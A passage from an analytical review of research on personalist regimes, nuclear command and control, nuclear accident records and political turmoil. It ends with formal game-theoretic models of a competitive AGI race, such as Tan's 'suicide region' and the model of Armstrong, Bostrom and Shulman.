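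Way and Weeks recognise a weakness in counting years of pursuit. Libya tried to build a bomb from 1970 to 2003 and never succeeded, so it contributes 34 years, while a competent government that succeeded in five years would contribute only five. Personalist regimes might therefore appear keener on nuclear weapons when they were only worse at building them. To check this, Way and Weeks also looked at when programmes began. In their simplest model, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as another regime to start a programme in a given year. This result is less certain because few programmes started.

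Dangerous surroundings could also explain the pattern, if they tend to produce both strongmen and bomb programmes. Way and Weeks adjusted for the number of a country's neighbours and, in some models, for its economic and military resources. They did not adjust for past conflicts in their main models, because personalist rule may itself cause conflicts, and adjusting for them would then distort the estimate of its total effect. They compare this to estimating how education affects earnings while holding occupation fixed, even though education helps people get better jobs.

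Their alternative models include rivalries and disputes, and the association with personalism held in those too. It also held when they compared the same countries over time and when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya, one at a time. But with only 15 or 17 programme starts, dropping several countries together might have changed the result more.

Some results depend on judgements about individual leaders. Way and Weeks count Mao and Stalin as personalist, although the classification they started from treats both men's governments as party regimes. This probably helps their argument. They do not count Iran under Ayatollah Khomeini as personalist, although many scholars would, and that probably hurts it.

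Way and Weeks start from the dictator's fear of his own army. A strong army could protect him from foreign attack, but its generals could also overthrow him. Saddam Hussein was so afraid of a coup that he limited communication even between senior officers, which made ordinary training and planning almost impossible. A nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are less likely than generals to attempt a coup. Way and Weeks add that personalist leaders often want the prestige of a bomb, and that few people at home can object to the cost. In the abstract of the published article, they describe nuclear weapons as an attractive solution to these leaders' concerns about "regime security".

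A leader who wants a bomb for protection may be trying to reduce the risks he faces. He may accept sanctions or an attack on his laboratories to get it, but his country would bear most of that harm, so his acceptance is little evidence of his attitude to a shared disaster. A more relevant motive is that foreign governments may hesitate to topple a nuclear-armed dictator because his weapons could fall into the hands of terrorists or a rogue faction. He then benefits from a danger to everyone and has a reason not to remove it. Way and Weeks did not measure whether dictators think this way, or whether they look after their weapons less carefully as a result.

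### States that could build a bomb

Some countries have nuclear latency: they could build nuclear weapons but have not done so. Studying these countries helps separate an interest in nuclear weapons from the behaviour that nuclear capability makes possible. If a personalist leader became more aggressive once he could build a bomb quickly, that would suggest he saw the option as protection for other ventures.

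Research on nuclear latency is mixed. Latent states are less likely to start conflicts if they have more veto players, meaning people or bodies whose consent the leader needs. This fits the argument that weak constraints are dangerous. But hawkish leaders start more disputes than dovish ones only in states without latency. In latent states, the leader's characteristics make no clear difference, which fits poorly with the argument about selecting violent leaders. Both findings measure only disputes that a government starts, so a latent state with a very dangerous enrichment plant would look safe if it started none.

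### Who wins a nuclear crisis

Crises between nuclear-armed states are more relevant here than ordinary disputes because both sides could suffer a nuclear disaster. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 such crises between 1945 and 2001. He used brinkmanship theory to argue that a state with a larger arsenal would be more willing to run risks, and found that such states were more likely to win. Democracy had no significant effect on who won.

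That result is weak evidence about regime type. Kroenig divided the crises into 52 pairings, each of which looks at a confrontation from one side, so the United States and the Soviet Union facing each other over Cuba counts as two pairings. If one side won, the other did not, so there are far fewer than 52 independent pieces of evidence.

A sample of this size can easily miss a substantial difference. If democracies really win 45% of the time and autocracies 25%, the usual test with 26 independent observations of each would fail to find a significant difference about two times in three. Real crises are not independent, so the chance of missing the difference is even higher.

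Another problem is that Kroenig measures democracy with the Polity score, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic governments to +10 for the most democratic. The score takes some account of limits on the leader's power, but combines them with other features, such as how a country chooses its leaders. Two governments can therefore have similar scores even if a party could remove the leader of one and nobody could remove the leader of the other.

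Treating all autocracies as one group could hide large differences between them. Suppose that personalist regimes cause a dangerous incident in 9% of their crises, institutionalised autocracies in 1% and democracies in 5%. If half the autocracies are personalist, autocracies as a whole have a rate of 5%, the same as democracies. A researcher who compared only democracies with autocracies would find no difference. Way and Weeks think that something similar happened in earlier research on which states seek nuclear weapons, much of which used the Polity score.

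Few personalist leaders took part in the crises in Kroenig's data, so a better measure would not fix the problem. The clearest examples are Stalin in the Korean War and Mao in the Soviet border conflict of 1969. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi never had nuclear weapons, and North Korea did not test one until 2006. Most of the crises were between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the United States was the democracy in most of the observations. This makes it hard to separate the effect of democracy from the effects of American wealth, geography or military plans.

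Winning a crisis is also a poor guide to risk tolerance, because even in Powell's 1988 model the more resolute state does not always win. Two crises can have the same winner even if one carried a 0.1% chance of disaster and the other a 10% chance. Kroenig's list also includes Able Archer, although historians still disagree about whether it was a crisis.

### Conflicting results and missing threats

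Other scholars dispute the main finding about larger arsenals. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, traces the latest round of the debate to two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization*, one by Kroenig and the other by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more successful than non-nuclear states at using threats to make another state give something up.

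The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann also included threats against states that had none. A larger arsenal could help against a nuclear opponent even if having nuclear weapons made little difference against a non-nuclear one. But the results still conflict more broadly, as Logan (2022) notes in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, which reviews the dispute and offers a different explanation of when arsenals matter. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Macdonald find such disagreement unsurprising, because a study's result depends on which of their four types of crisis the researcher includes and how she codes them.

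In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Sechser and Fuhrmann find from case histories that leaders often decline to manipulate nuclear risk even when they have the means. If so, many nuclear crises were not contests in risk-taking, and we cannot infer from their outcomes who would have accepted more risk. This restraint suggests that many leaders find the danger too great for the stakes. It is much weaker evidence about accidents, because a leader who never makes a nuclear threat may still tolerate unreliable warning systems for decades.

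Research on threats also bears on the idea that leaders who would lose power by conceding will run greater risks. According to a well-known argument, voters punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down, so foreign governments should take a democracy's threats more seriously. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, replied that insiders in many autocracies can also punish a leader for backing down. Democracies should then have no great advantage over most autocracies in making credible threats, though they might have one over personalist regimes, where nobody can punish the leader.

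Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data that seemed to support the democratic advantage and found few successful threats by democracies. They judged that most of the apparent democratic victories "are not actually successful threats" (quoted in Washington Monthly, *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies*, 2012). For example, if a democracy's navy seizes a disputed island without warning and keeps it, a dataset may record a victory even though nobody made a threat. When Downes and Sechser used data they considered better suited to the question, threats by democracies were no more effective than threats by other states.

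This is a good reason to doubt that democratic leaders are generally seen as more committed than autocrats, but it does not show that all leaders accept the same risks. A threat can fail because the target doubts it, because the demand is too large or because the target would rather fight than concede. The study is most useful here as a warning about data, since researchers had spent years testing a claim about threats on records of disputes, many of which contained no threats.

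### Why crises are a misleading sample

The same mistake is possible with accident risk. To judge a leader's risk tolerance, we need to know how likely a disaster was, how much of the danger she knew about, and what she would have given up to reduce it. None of these studies recorded those facts, and who started or won a dispute is a poor substitute for them.

Adding more crises would not solve the problem, because leaders partly choose which crises to enter. Suppose that standing firm in any dispute carries a 4% chance of disaster, and that two leaders each face 100 disputes, 10 of which concern vital interests. Both would accept a 10% risk to protect a vital interest. Over anything else, the cautious leader would accept a 1% risk and the reckless leader a 5% risk.

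The cautious leader stands firm in 10 disputes and the reckless leader in all 100, so the reckless leader exposes the world to danger ten times as often. But across the disputes that become crises, the cautious leader's average risk tolerance is 10%, while the reckless leader's is only 5.5%. A researcher who studied only crises would wrongly conclude that the cautious leader tolerated more risk.

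Rivals may also avoid provoking a leader they think is reckless, which leaves him with fewer crises than his behaviour would otherwise produce. One remedy is to study who starts nuclear crises as well as who wins them. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* does this for the size of arsenals, and its results cast doubt on the claim that nuclear superiority has important effects at the stage when crises begin. A similar study of regime type would need to include quiet periods and disputes that never became crises.

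Regime labels may also hide important differences. Rizwan Asghar argues that relations between civilian leaders and the armed forces change how nuclear weapons affect the chance of war, according to UC Davis' *Recent PhD Dr. Rizwan Asghar publishes article on nuclear weapons*. If he is right, two democracies, or two personalist regimes, with similar arsenals could behave quite differently.

Predicting anything about AI from research on who starts wars requires assuming that leaders who are quick to use force are also careless about disasters that would harm them. No result described so far supports that assumption.

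### A dataset that would measure accident risk

A better test would record what governments did about danger rather than who won. Researchers could divide each nuclear state's history into three-month periods, including the calm ones, and record four kinds of behaviour in each.

| Behaviour | What researchers would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Who ordered the alert, which forces it covered and whether the rival was meant to notice | Some exercises look like alerts |
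| Close encounters | How near ships or aircraft came to each other, and whether their crews had orders to do it | Crews may act on their own |
| Delegated launch authority | Which officers could use nuclear weapons without asking the leader, and under what conditions | Governments keep this secret |
| Steps to reduce risk | Cancelled flights, withdrawn forces, safer procedures and direct communication with the rival | Some steps are only for show |

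The question about whether the rival was meant to notice would distinguish brinkmanship from danger that a leader accepts as a side effect. The last row matters most for measuring risk tolerance, because leaders often have to give something up to make an accident less likely. In October 1962, for instance, Malinovsky gave up some ability to defend Cuba by keeping Soviet fighters there on the ground to avoid a collision. A dataset that lists only winners and losers would not record that decision.

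Researchers would also have to record what leaders knew. Suppose that advisers warn constrained leaders of 50 dangers, and the leaders act on 30. Advisers to personalist leaders are more frightened and report only 20 dangers, of which the leaders act on 12. The constrained leaders have dealt with more dangers, but both groups acted on 60% of the warnings they received. In this example, personalist rule would be more dangerous because advisers report fewer dangers, even though both groups of leaders tolerate the same risk. Records of such warnings, however, are among the last documents a secretive government releases.

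The danger of each situation would be harder to code than the leader's response. Experts know how every crisis ended, so they may underestimate how dangerous it was. Researchers could ask several experts to judge each situation from the information available at the time, without naming the country where possible. They should also keep disagreements in the data. Miles and Perroots, for example, would describe the Soviet air alert of November 1983 very differently, and averaging their views would hide what they disagree about.

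Open governments would still appear to have more accidents than secretive ones. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing a state's own records with those of its rival. Suppose a government's files list 20 close encounters in a decade, its rival's files list 15, and 10 appear in both. The rival recorded half of the encounters in the government's files, so it probably recorded about half of all encounters. That implies a total of about 30, compared with the 25 in at least one list. This method assumes the two sets of records are independent, but dramatic encounters are more likely to appear in both, so the true total would probably be higher. The method cannot help with accidents the rival had no chance of seeing, such as those inside a missile base.

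Even a good dataset would contain few personalist leaders with nuclear weapons. It might include Stalin, Mao and the Kims of North Korea, and possibly Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in their later years. Researchers could find hundreds of close encounters under these leaders, but a hundred decisions by Stalin would still be evidence about only one leader. Researchers could learn more by comparing governments before and after a leader consolidated power or died. For example, they could compare China under Mao with China after him, when it had the same borders and many of the same officers.

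If personalist leaders received the same warnings as other leaders, with similar stakes, but took fewer steps to reduce the danger, that would be evidence that they tolerate more risk. If they responded similarly but had more unauthorised incidents, the problem would be their control over their forces. If they ordered more alerts that they wanted rivals to notice, they would be practising brinkmanship more often, though perhaps only because it worked better for them. Researchers could study more regimes by including accidents with reactors or pathogens, since many more governments have run those risks than have had nuclear weapons.

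## Command systems, leaders' judgement and accident records

Nobody has yet built a dataset of that kind, but researchers have studied parts of the problem. Some have compared how governments control their nuclear weapons, others have studied how dictators make decisions, and historians have traced what happened to nuclear weapons during coups and revolts. Much of this work concerns secret arrangements that outsiders can only partly reconstruct.

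### Always and never

In the early 1990s Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, described what he called the always/never dilemma. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when the leader orders their use, and never to go off without that order. Most measures that serve one goal undermine the other. For example, requiring a submarine crew to have a code from the capital before it can fire makes the crew less likely to start a war by mistake, but it may also let an enemy prevent retaliation by attacking the capital and killing the leader.

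Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 missile crews, and a surprise attack would have a 50% chance of killing everyone who knows the launch codes. If the crews need the codes to fire, retaliation would fail half the time after such an attack. If they don't, and each crew has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of firing without orders, the chance of at least one unauthorized launch is about 0.1% a year, or 5% over 50 years. A government that expects an attack may accept that risk when one that feels safe would not, even if both fear accidents equally. A country's rules for its missile crews are therefore poor evidence of its leader's risk tolerance.

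Democracies were slow to protect their nuclear weapons against misuse. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, report that in 1960 a committee of the US Congress found a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine guarding American nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States then developed permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code. President Charles de Gaulle of France thought his commanders would recognise his voice if he gave the order to use nuclear weapons. Until 1998 Britain had nuclear bombs that crews armed by turning a bicycle lock key.

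### When officers can fire

Every government must eventually hand its weapons to people who can fire them, and Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that researchers should ask when it does so. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Arceneaux (2023) uses this timing to define three types of control in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*. The timing depends on when officers gain the ability to fire, whether or not they have permission to use it.

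| Type of control | When officers can fire | Usual arrangements | Main danger | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Complete weapons with few or no locks | An accidental or unauthorised launch | Britain; the United States during the Cold War |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Warheads stored separately until a crisis, with locks that crews can bypass | Escalation as the weapons leave storage | Pakistan, Russia, North Korea |
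| Assertive | Late in a crisis or war | Warheads stored separately, often with strong locks | An attack that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation | China, India, South Africa in the 1980s |

Some of these labels are uncertain. Narang suspects that India might also hand over its weapons early in a crisis. Arceneaux writes that Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff must act together to authorise a launch, but a decade earlier Tertrais wrote that most informed sources thought any one of the three could do it.

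*Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux's doctoral dissertation (2019), explains a government's choice of nuclear command system by three causes. One is a neighbour with a much stronger conventional army. A government whose own army could not stop an invasion may give nuclear weapons to commanders near the border, so that the invader has to fear a nuclear response. This builds into the command system a threat that leaves something to chance, because the invader cannot be sure that the leader could restrain a frightened commander.

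Domestic threats to the regime, such as a possible coup, have the opposite effect, because a leader who fears his own officers has good reason to keep nuclear weapons away from them. Arceneaux expects a government to choose delegative control if it faces only the foreign threat, assertive control if it faces only the domestic threat, and conditional control, as a compromise, if it faces both. If a government faces neither threat, its choice depends on the third cause, the military's autonomy. Officers generally want custody of their weapons, and powerful armed forces are more likely to get it.

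Pakistan fits this theory well. It fears both India's larger army and unrest at home, and it appears to keep its warheads unassembled in peacetime but plans to assemble them early in a crisis. France is harder to explain, because it seems to have delegated authority over its nuclear weapons in peacetime during the Cold War despite an attempted coup in 1961. Arceneaux and Feaver compared eight countries in a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, edited by Narang and Sagan (2022), and found that every explanation they considered had a mixed record. Some governments also kept old arrangements after the reasons for them had gone.

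Regime type does not predict the type of control well either. Britain and India are both democracies, but Britain delegates in peacetime while India keeps tight control until late in a crisis. China kept tight control under Mao and has continued to do so under his less dominant successors.

### Fear of coups and fear of decapitation

Personalist rule could affect how leaders control their weapons in two opposite ways, though it is not one of Arceneaux's causes. A dictator who fears a coup will want the warheads under his own control, which makes an unauthorised launch less likely. But he may also fear decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership before it can respond. If nobody else has clear authority to order retaliation, his death could make the whole arsenal useless, which gives him a reason to let officers fire on their own once he thinks an attack is coming.

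The evidence for the effect of coups is somewhat better than the evidence for decapitation. Unrest at home coincided with tight control in China during the 1960s and in South Africa under apartheid. China and India kept tight control even when their forces were vulnerable to nuclear attack, though fear of decapitation should have led them to delegate. Arceneaux and Feaver found that fear of a conventional invasion had a clearer influence.

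North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, may be responding to both fears. State media have announced that only the supreme commander can order the use of nuclear weapons, and a party committee holds the warheads in peacetime. But state media have also said that the weapons must be ready to fire at any moment, and Arceneaux and Feaver think Kim would probably hand them to lower-level commanders early in a crisis. They found no evidence that the weapons have technical locks. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea once controlled its nuclear forces through its mobile phone network, which an enemy could easily jam.

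A regime like this might have an excellent safety record in peacetime and still be very dangerous in a crisis. Suppose the daily chance of an unauthorised launch is 1 in a million while the warheads are in storage and 1 in 1,000 after inexperienced crews receive them. If the regime has one ten-day crisis in five years, the chance of an unauthorised launch is about 1% during the crisis and about 0.2% over the rest of the period, so the crisis accounts for more than four-fifths of the risk.

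The crews might well be inexperienced, because a leader who keeps officers away from nuclear weapons also prevents them from practising. The enemy might also mistake the handover for attack preparations, when both sides are most likely to misread each other.

Tight control also does nothing to prevent a launch that the leader orders by mistake. Democracies share this weakness. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the US president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Bruce Blair, an American expert whom Tertrais quotes, doubted that any safeguards could reliably prevent "misbehavior at the very apex of government". If democracies are safer in this respect, it may be because their leaders hear better advice and have more people around them willing to object.

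### Loyal advisers and confident leaders

In a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan, who had earlier studied near misses in the American nuclear forces, argued that personalist dictators are the most dangerous owners of nuclear weapons. He thinks they are more likely than other leaders to seek the weapons and to use them. They value loyalty over competence, so the people around them rarely question a mistaken assumption. Saddam Hussein consulted only his son-in-law before invading Kuwait in 1990. He also forbade his intelligence agencies to report on the United States because he considered it his own speciality.

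Sagan uses a false alarm to show how the same habits could cause an accident. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile. American military sensors had detected nothing, and officers quickly reported the error. Sagan asks what would happen if someone made the same mistake in North Korea, which says it will strike first if it believes an American attack is imminent. The country relies on old Soviet radar technology and has no independent satellites to check a warning, and an officer who admitted a mistake might be executed.

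Only part of this danger comes from personalist rule. Access to satellites and better sensors depends more on a country's wealth than on its type of government. Fear of admitting a mistake is more closely tied to the regime, but Sagan supports that point with examples and does not compare how often officers in different regimes report errors. Several of his examples also concern deliberate aggression, such as Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which shows how badly he judged his enemies but not how he would have responded to a false radar warning.

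Sagan also writes that the world had faced only one nuclear-armed personalist dictator before Kim: Stalin, who had the bomb from 1949 to 1953. Way and Weeks count Mao as personalist too, and he had nuclear weapons from 1964 until his death in 1976. If they are right, Sagan left out twelve years in which such a leader had the bomb and did not use it. One leader's restraint cannot settle the question, but it matters because there are so few cases.

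Rose McDermott, who had revised Schelling's theory with Reid Pauly, argues from psychology in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026). She reviews evidence that people are often more confident than they are accurate. In one experiment with simulated war games, overconfident players were more likely to attack, and the pattern was particularly strong among men. McDermott argues that personalist leaders are especially prone to overconfidence because bold gambles helped many of them take power, so they trust their instincts, and because frightened advisers seldom correct them.

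She extends this argument to new technologies, including AI. Few people fully understand the risks of a new technology, so a leader depends heavily on experts who will describe them honestly. A leader who has surrounded himself with loyalists may have no such experts, or may ignore those he has. In an AI race, he might therefore underestimate the chance of losing control.

McDermott's examples also show that democratic leaders can shut out dissent. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter was planning a military rescue of American hostages in Iran, which his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed. Carter held the decisive meetings when Vance was out of town. Unlike officials in Saddam's Iraq, Vance could resign in protest without fearing for his life. He did resign, but this didn't stop the mission, which failed.

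| Claim | Evidence | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident people are more likely to attack | War games reviewed by McDermott | Measured in players, not heads of government |
| Personalist leaders are more overconfident than other leaders | How they gain power and whom they appoint | Inferred from general psychology |
| Their advisers hide more bad news | Cases such as Saddam's Iraq | Illustrated by examples, without a comparison of rates |
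| Personalist regimes are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons | Statistics by Way and Weeks | Measured |
| Personalist regimes have more nuclear accidents | No systematic comparison | Not measured |

### Nuclear weapons during political turmoil

A political crisis can severely test a command system, because officers may have to decide whose orders to obey. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop de Gaulle from ending French rule in Algeria. Scientists were preparing to explode a nuclear device at a test site in the Sahara, and de Gaulle ordered them to bring the test forward. The leader of the coup, Maurice Challe, telephoned the general in charge, Jean Thiry, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for the rebels.

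Thiry hesitated but went ahead with the test on 25 April. The scientists had postponed it to 1 May because the device was not ready. The device exploded with only a fraction of the expected force. According to one account, the scientists had sent a guarded convoy to the test tower as a decoy while an engineer drove the core there in his small Citroën.

Early accounts claimed that France had exploded the device to keep it out of rebel hands, while a terrorism expert later dismissed the story as a myth. Tertrais, who examined the episode in detail, thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge, though fear of capture probably affected the timing at the site. The rebels never tried to seize the device, and they could hardly have used it as a weapon because it was not designed for transport.

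China came closer to losing control. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against his supposed enemies, and encouraged young radicals, the Red Guards, to attack officials. Workers at the main nuclear weapons factory split into rival factions. That October the new missile force tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead, firing it over populated areas. Some observers thought nobody had authorised the test. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear programme, wrote that the consequences of a failure would have been "too ghastly to contemplate".

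Early in 1967 Mao's nephew led a group that tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie ordered others to intercept it. The military commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the nuclear test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. In March the government put the army in charge of the weapons factory, and by 1969 officials were moving the main warhead store to a remote mountain area. In his chapter on China in Sokolski and Tertrais's book, Mark Stokes thinks the unrest may explain the move, but he also considers fear of a Soviet attack as a possible reason. A special unit still keeps most of China's warheads there, away from the missile bases.

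China's experience suggests that personalist rule can have both expected effects, endangering nuclear weapons and tightening control over them. Mao's Cultural Revolution caused disorder that put the weapons at risk, and fear of losing them probably led to stricter control. The second effect is less certain because a separate organisation had managed the warheads since 1964, two years before the disorder began.

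The Soviet Union had a different problem in its last years, as the central government lost authority. In January 1990 rebels in Azerbaijan stormed the perimeter of an army base and tried to steal the nuclear weapons inside. Moscow began hurriedly withdrawing smaller nuclear weapons from the outlying republics. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters for a time held all three briefcases that Soviet leaders used to communicate with the nuclear forces. The chiefs of the three strategic services then cut the plotters off from the command system, which was safer than strictly obeying whoever held the briefcases.

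Authority can remain unclear after a crisis, as it did in Pakistan. After the country's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, died in 1988, the new president kept the secret nuclear files from the prime minister, then gave them to the army when he left office in 1993. During the 1990s, the scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network copied three Pakistani warhead designs and passed at least one to Libya. Even so, Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, argues that political instability endangered the weapons less than many people believed.

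These countries had very different governments. France was a democracy, Mao's China was personalist, the Soviet Union was a collapsing institutionalised autocracy, and Pakistan's army dominated a succession of civilian and military rulers. Tertrais counts them as four of nine nuclear-armed states, excluding Israel, and places North Korea among the five with more stable institutions. The cases are better evidence that political upheaval endangers nuclear weapons than that any one kind of regime does. But a similar crisis might have happened in North Korea without outsiders hearing about it.

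### What accident records leave out

Tertrais's list of failures in nuclear security and control contains 27 entries between 1961 and 2010. Eleven involve American weapons, warning systems or presidents, and eight involve the Soviet Union or its successor states. All eight date from 1990 or later, although the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The list leaves out weapons accidents and purely technical false alarms, and the Soviet collapse undoubtedly caused some new problems, but the previous forty years of Soviet control very likely also produced lapses serious enough to include.

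The US Defense Department has published descriptions of 32 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. Neither Russia nor China has published a comparable list. Even complete lists would need careful comparison, because the United States had thousands of weapons and for years kept some of them on bombers in flight. A country that stored a few dozen warheads in a mountain would have had far fewer opportunities for an accident, even if its officers were careless.

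Secrecy can also make later accidents more likely by preventing people from learning from earlier ones. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's role until 1992. Before the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, Soviet engineers had discovered a dangerous flaw in the reactor's control rods, but the operators apparently did not know about it. A similar failure preceded the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in March 1979. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant and the operators misread what was happening, but nobody effectively warned the crew at Three Mile Island. The two countries differed more clearly in how they reported the accidents afterwards. A presidential commission published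 its criticisms of the American industry and its regulator within seven months, whereas the Soviet account of Chernobyl in August 1986 put most of the blame on the operators and played down the flaw in the control rods. The Soviet Union hid such information even though it no longer had a personalist leader, since by then the Communist Party could remove whoever led it.

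## Formal models of an AI race with a shared disaster

No country has yet built AGI, so there are no records of an AGI race like those of nuclear crises and accidents. Researchers have instead used mathematical models to work out what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions. The numbers in these models are mostly illustrative, so the models are poor evidence of how dangerous a race would be. The models are more useful for identifying which beliefs would make a race hard to stop. The main disagreement is about whether the prospect of a worse disaster would make countries more cautious.

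*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) started this line of work. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a team's own safe success is worth 1. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

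Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and skill somewhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five such teams and falls to zero with two teams whose enmity is 0.5. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 know their own skill, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are weak or closely matched have more reason to cut corners.

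### How the disaster cancels out

Tan models when a country would deploy an AGI that it knows might cause a catastrophe. Tan published the first version of the model, *The Suicide Region*, in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. In standard economic theory, investors delay an irreversible project if its results are very uncertain. Tan wanted to explain why the United States and China were speeding up instead.

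In the model, one of two countries deploys AGI first and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. A safe AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and the chance that it is safe is π. If it is unsafe, each country suffers harm D. Assuming that the winner takes the whole prize, the leader's expected payoff is

πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The follower gets no prize and pays no deployment cost, so its payoff is

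−(1 − π)D.

A country prefers to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, leaving

V > I/π.

Suppose deployment costs 1 (I) and has an 80% chance of being safe (π), and each country would lose 100 (D) if it went wrong. Countries start racing when the prize (V) is worth 1.25. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which is 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because countries in it race to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off.

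For example, if the prize is worth 10, the leader's expected payoff is 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and the follower's is −20. Both would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. But a country that is sure its rival will deploy goes first, because −13 is better than −20. If the disaster were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −193 and −200, and going first would still be better by 7.

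| Harm from disaster (D) | Racing starts at | Deployment pays above | Width of the suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 250 |

A worse disaster therefore does not deter the race, and it widens the range of prizes for which racing is self-destructive. The width of this range is the second threshold minus the first. Tan's paper reverses the subtraction, which would make the width negative, but this slip does not affect the argument.

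Tan includes an equation for how the value of AGI changes randomly over time, but acknowledges that neither threshold depends on it. If the follower received a share S of the prize instead of nothing, D would still cancel, and racing would start at I/[π(1 − 2S)]. Sharing the prize makes countries less eager to go first, but in the example the follower would need about 49% of it for the suicide region to disappear.

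In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or to defend itself perfectly against one. If he is right, a runner-up with nuclear weapons would keep its independence, and the fear of coming second is exaggerated. That would weaken the motive for racing, but the disaster would still not affect Tan's comparison. It would do so only if the countries had different beliefs about what happens if one of them waits.

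### The same threshold in a nuclear crisis

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear version, π is the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, and D is the harm from retaliation if the strike fails. If neither side strikes, peace continues, so waiting is worth 0. A first strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 26.25, and it rises to 251.25 if D is 1,000. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Tan concludes that for AGI, mutually assured destruction is "no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition".

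But 26.25 is also the point at which deploying AGI becomes worthwhile in itself. The racing thresholds for nuclear weapons and AGI differ because Tan assumes that a nuclear rival will wait and an AGI rival will not. A leader certain that enemy missiles would arrive tomorrow whatever she did would also gain little by holding back. Conversely, a government certain that its rival would not deploy AGI would have to weigh the full cost of a disaster, as in a nuclear crisis.

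Tan treats the nuclear and AI cases differently because a nuclear power that waits keeps its second strike, while a country that waits in the AI race may have no way to punish the winner. Giving way in Tan's model also leaves the danger in place because the rival carries on, whereas a leader who gives way in Powell's brinkmanship formula escapes the disaster.

### If the rival might wait

Certainty about a rival is rare, so it is worth adding a probability that Tan's paper leaves out. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if this country waits. With probability 1 − q, nobody deploys and nothing changes. Waiting is then worth −q(1 − π)D, and deploying first is better if V is greater than

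V* = [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π.

| Chance that the rival deploys (q) | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 0.5 | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| 0 | 26.25 | 251.25 |

The disaster cancels completely only in the first row. Even if a country is 90% sure that its rival will deploy, a disaster ten times worse raises the threshold from 3.75 to 26.25. So a worse disaster can deter a race if each side sees some chance that the other will hold back.

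These beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If the prize is worth 10 and D is 100, a country should deploy if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above 65%. Two countries that each put the chance at 80% will both deploy, while two that each put it at 50% will both wait, even though both pairs have the same technology, prize and fear of disaster.

The extra term also helps show that Tan's formula leaves out the harm of coming second. Tan describes second place as a loss of sovereignty, but a follower whose rival succeeds safely gets 0, the same as if nobody had deployed. Suppose domination by the rival had a payoff of -10 instead. With an even chance that the rival deploys, the threshold would fall from 13.75 to 8.75. Fear of domination is therefore a reason to race even if the rival might wait, and people who disagree about how bad second place would be will also disagree about how much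 trust is enough.

Monitoring could raise or lower q. Tan expects inspections to calm the race if they reveal that a rival is years from being able to deploy. But the lagging country might rush out an unsafe system before it loses its chance if inspections show that the rival has almost finished. Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about one's competitors can make a race more dangerous.

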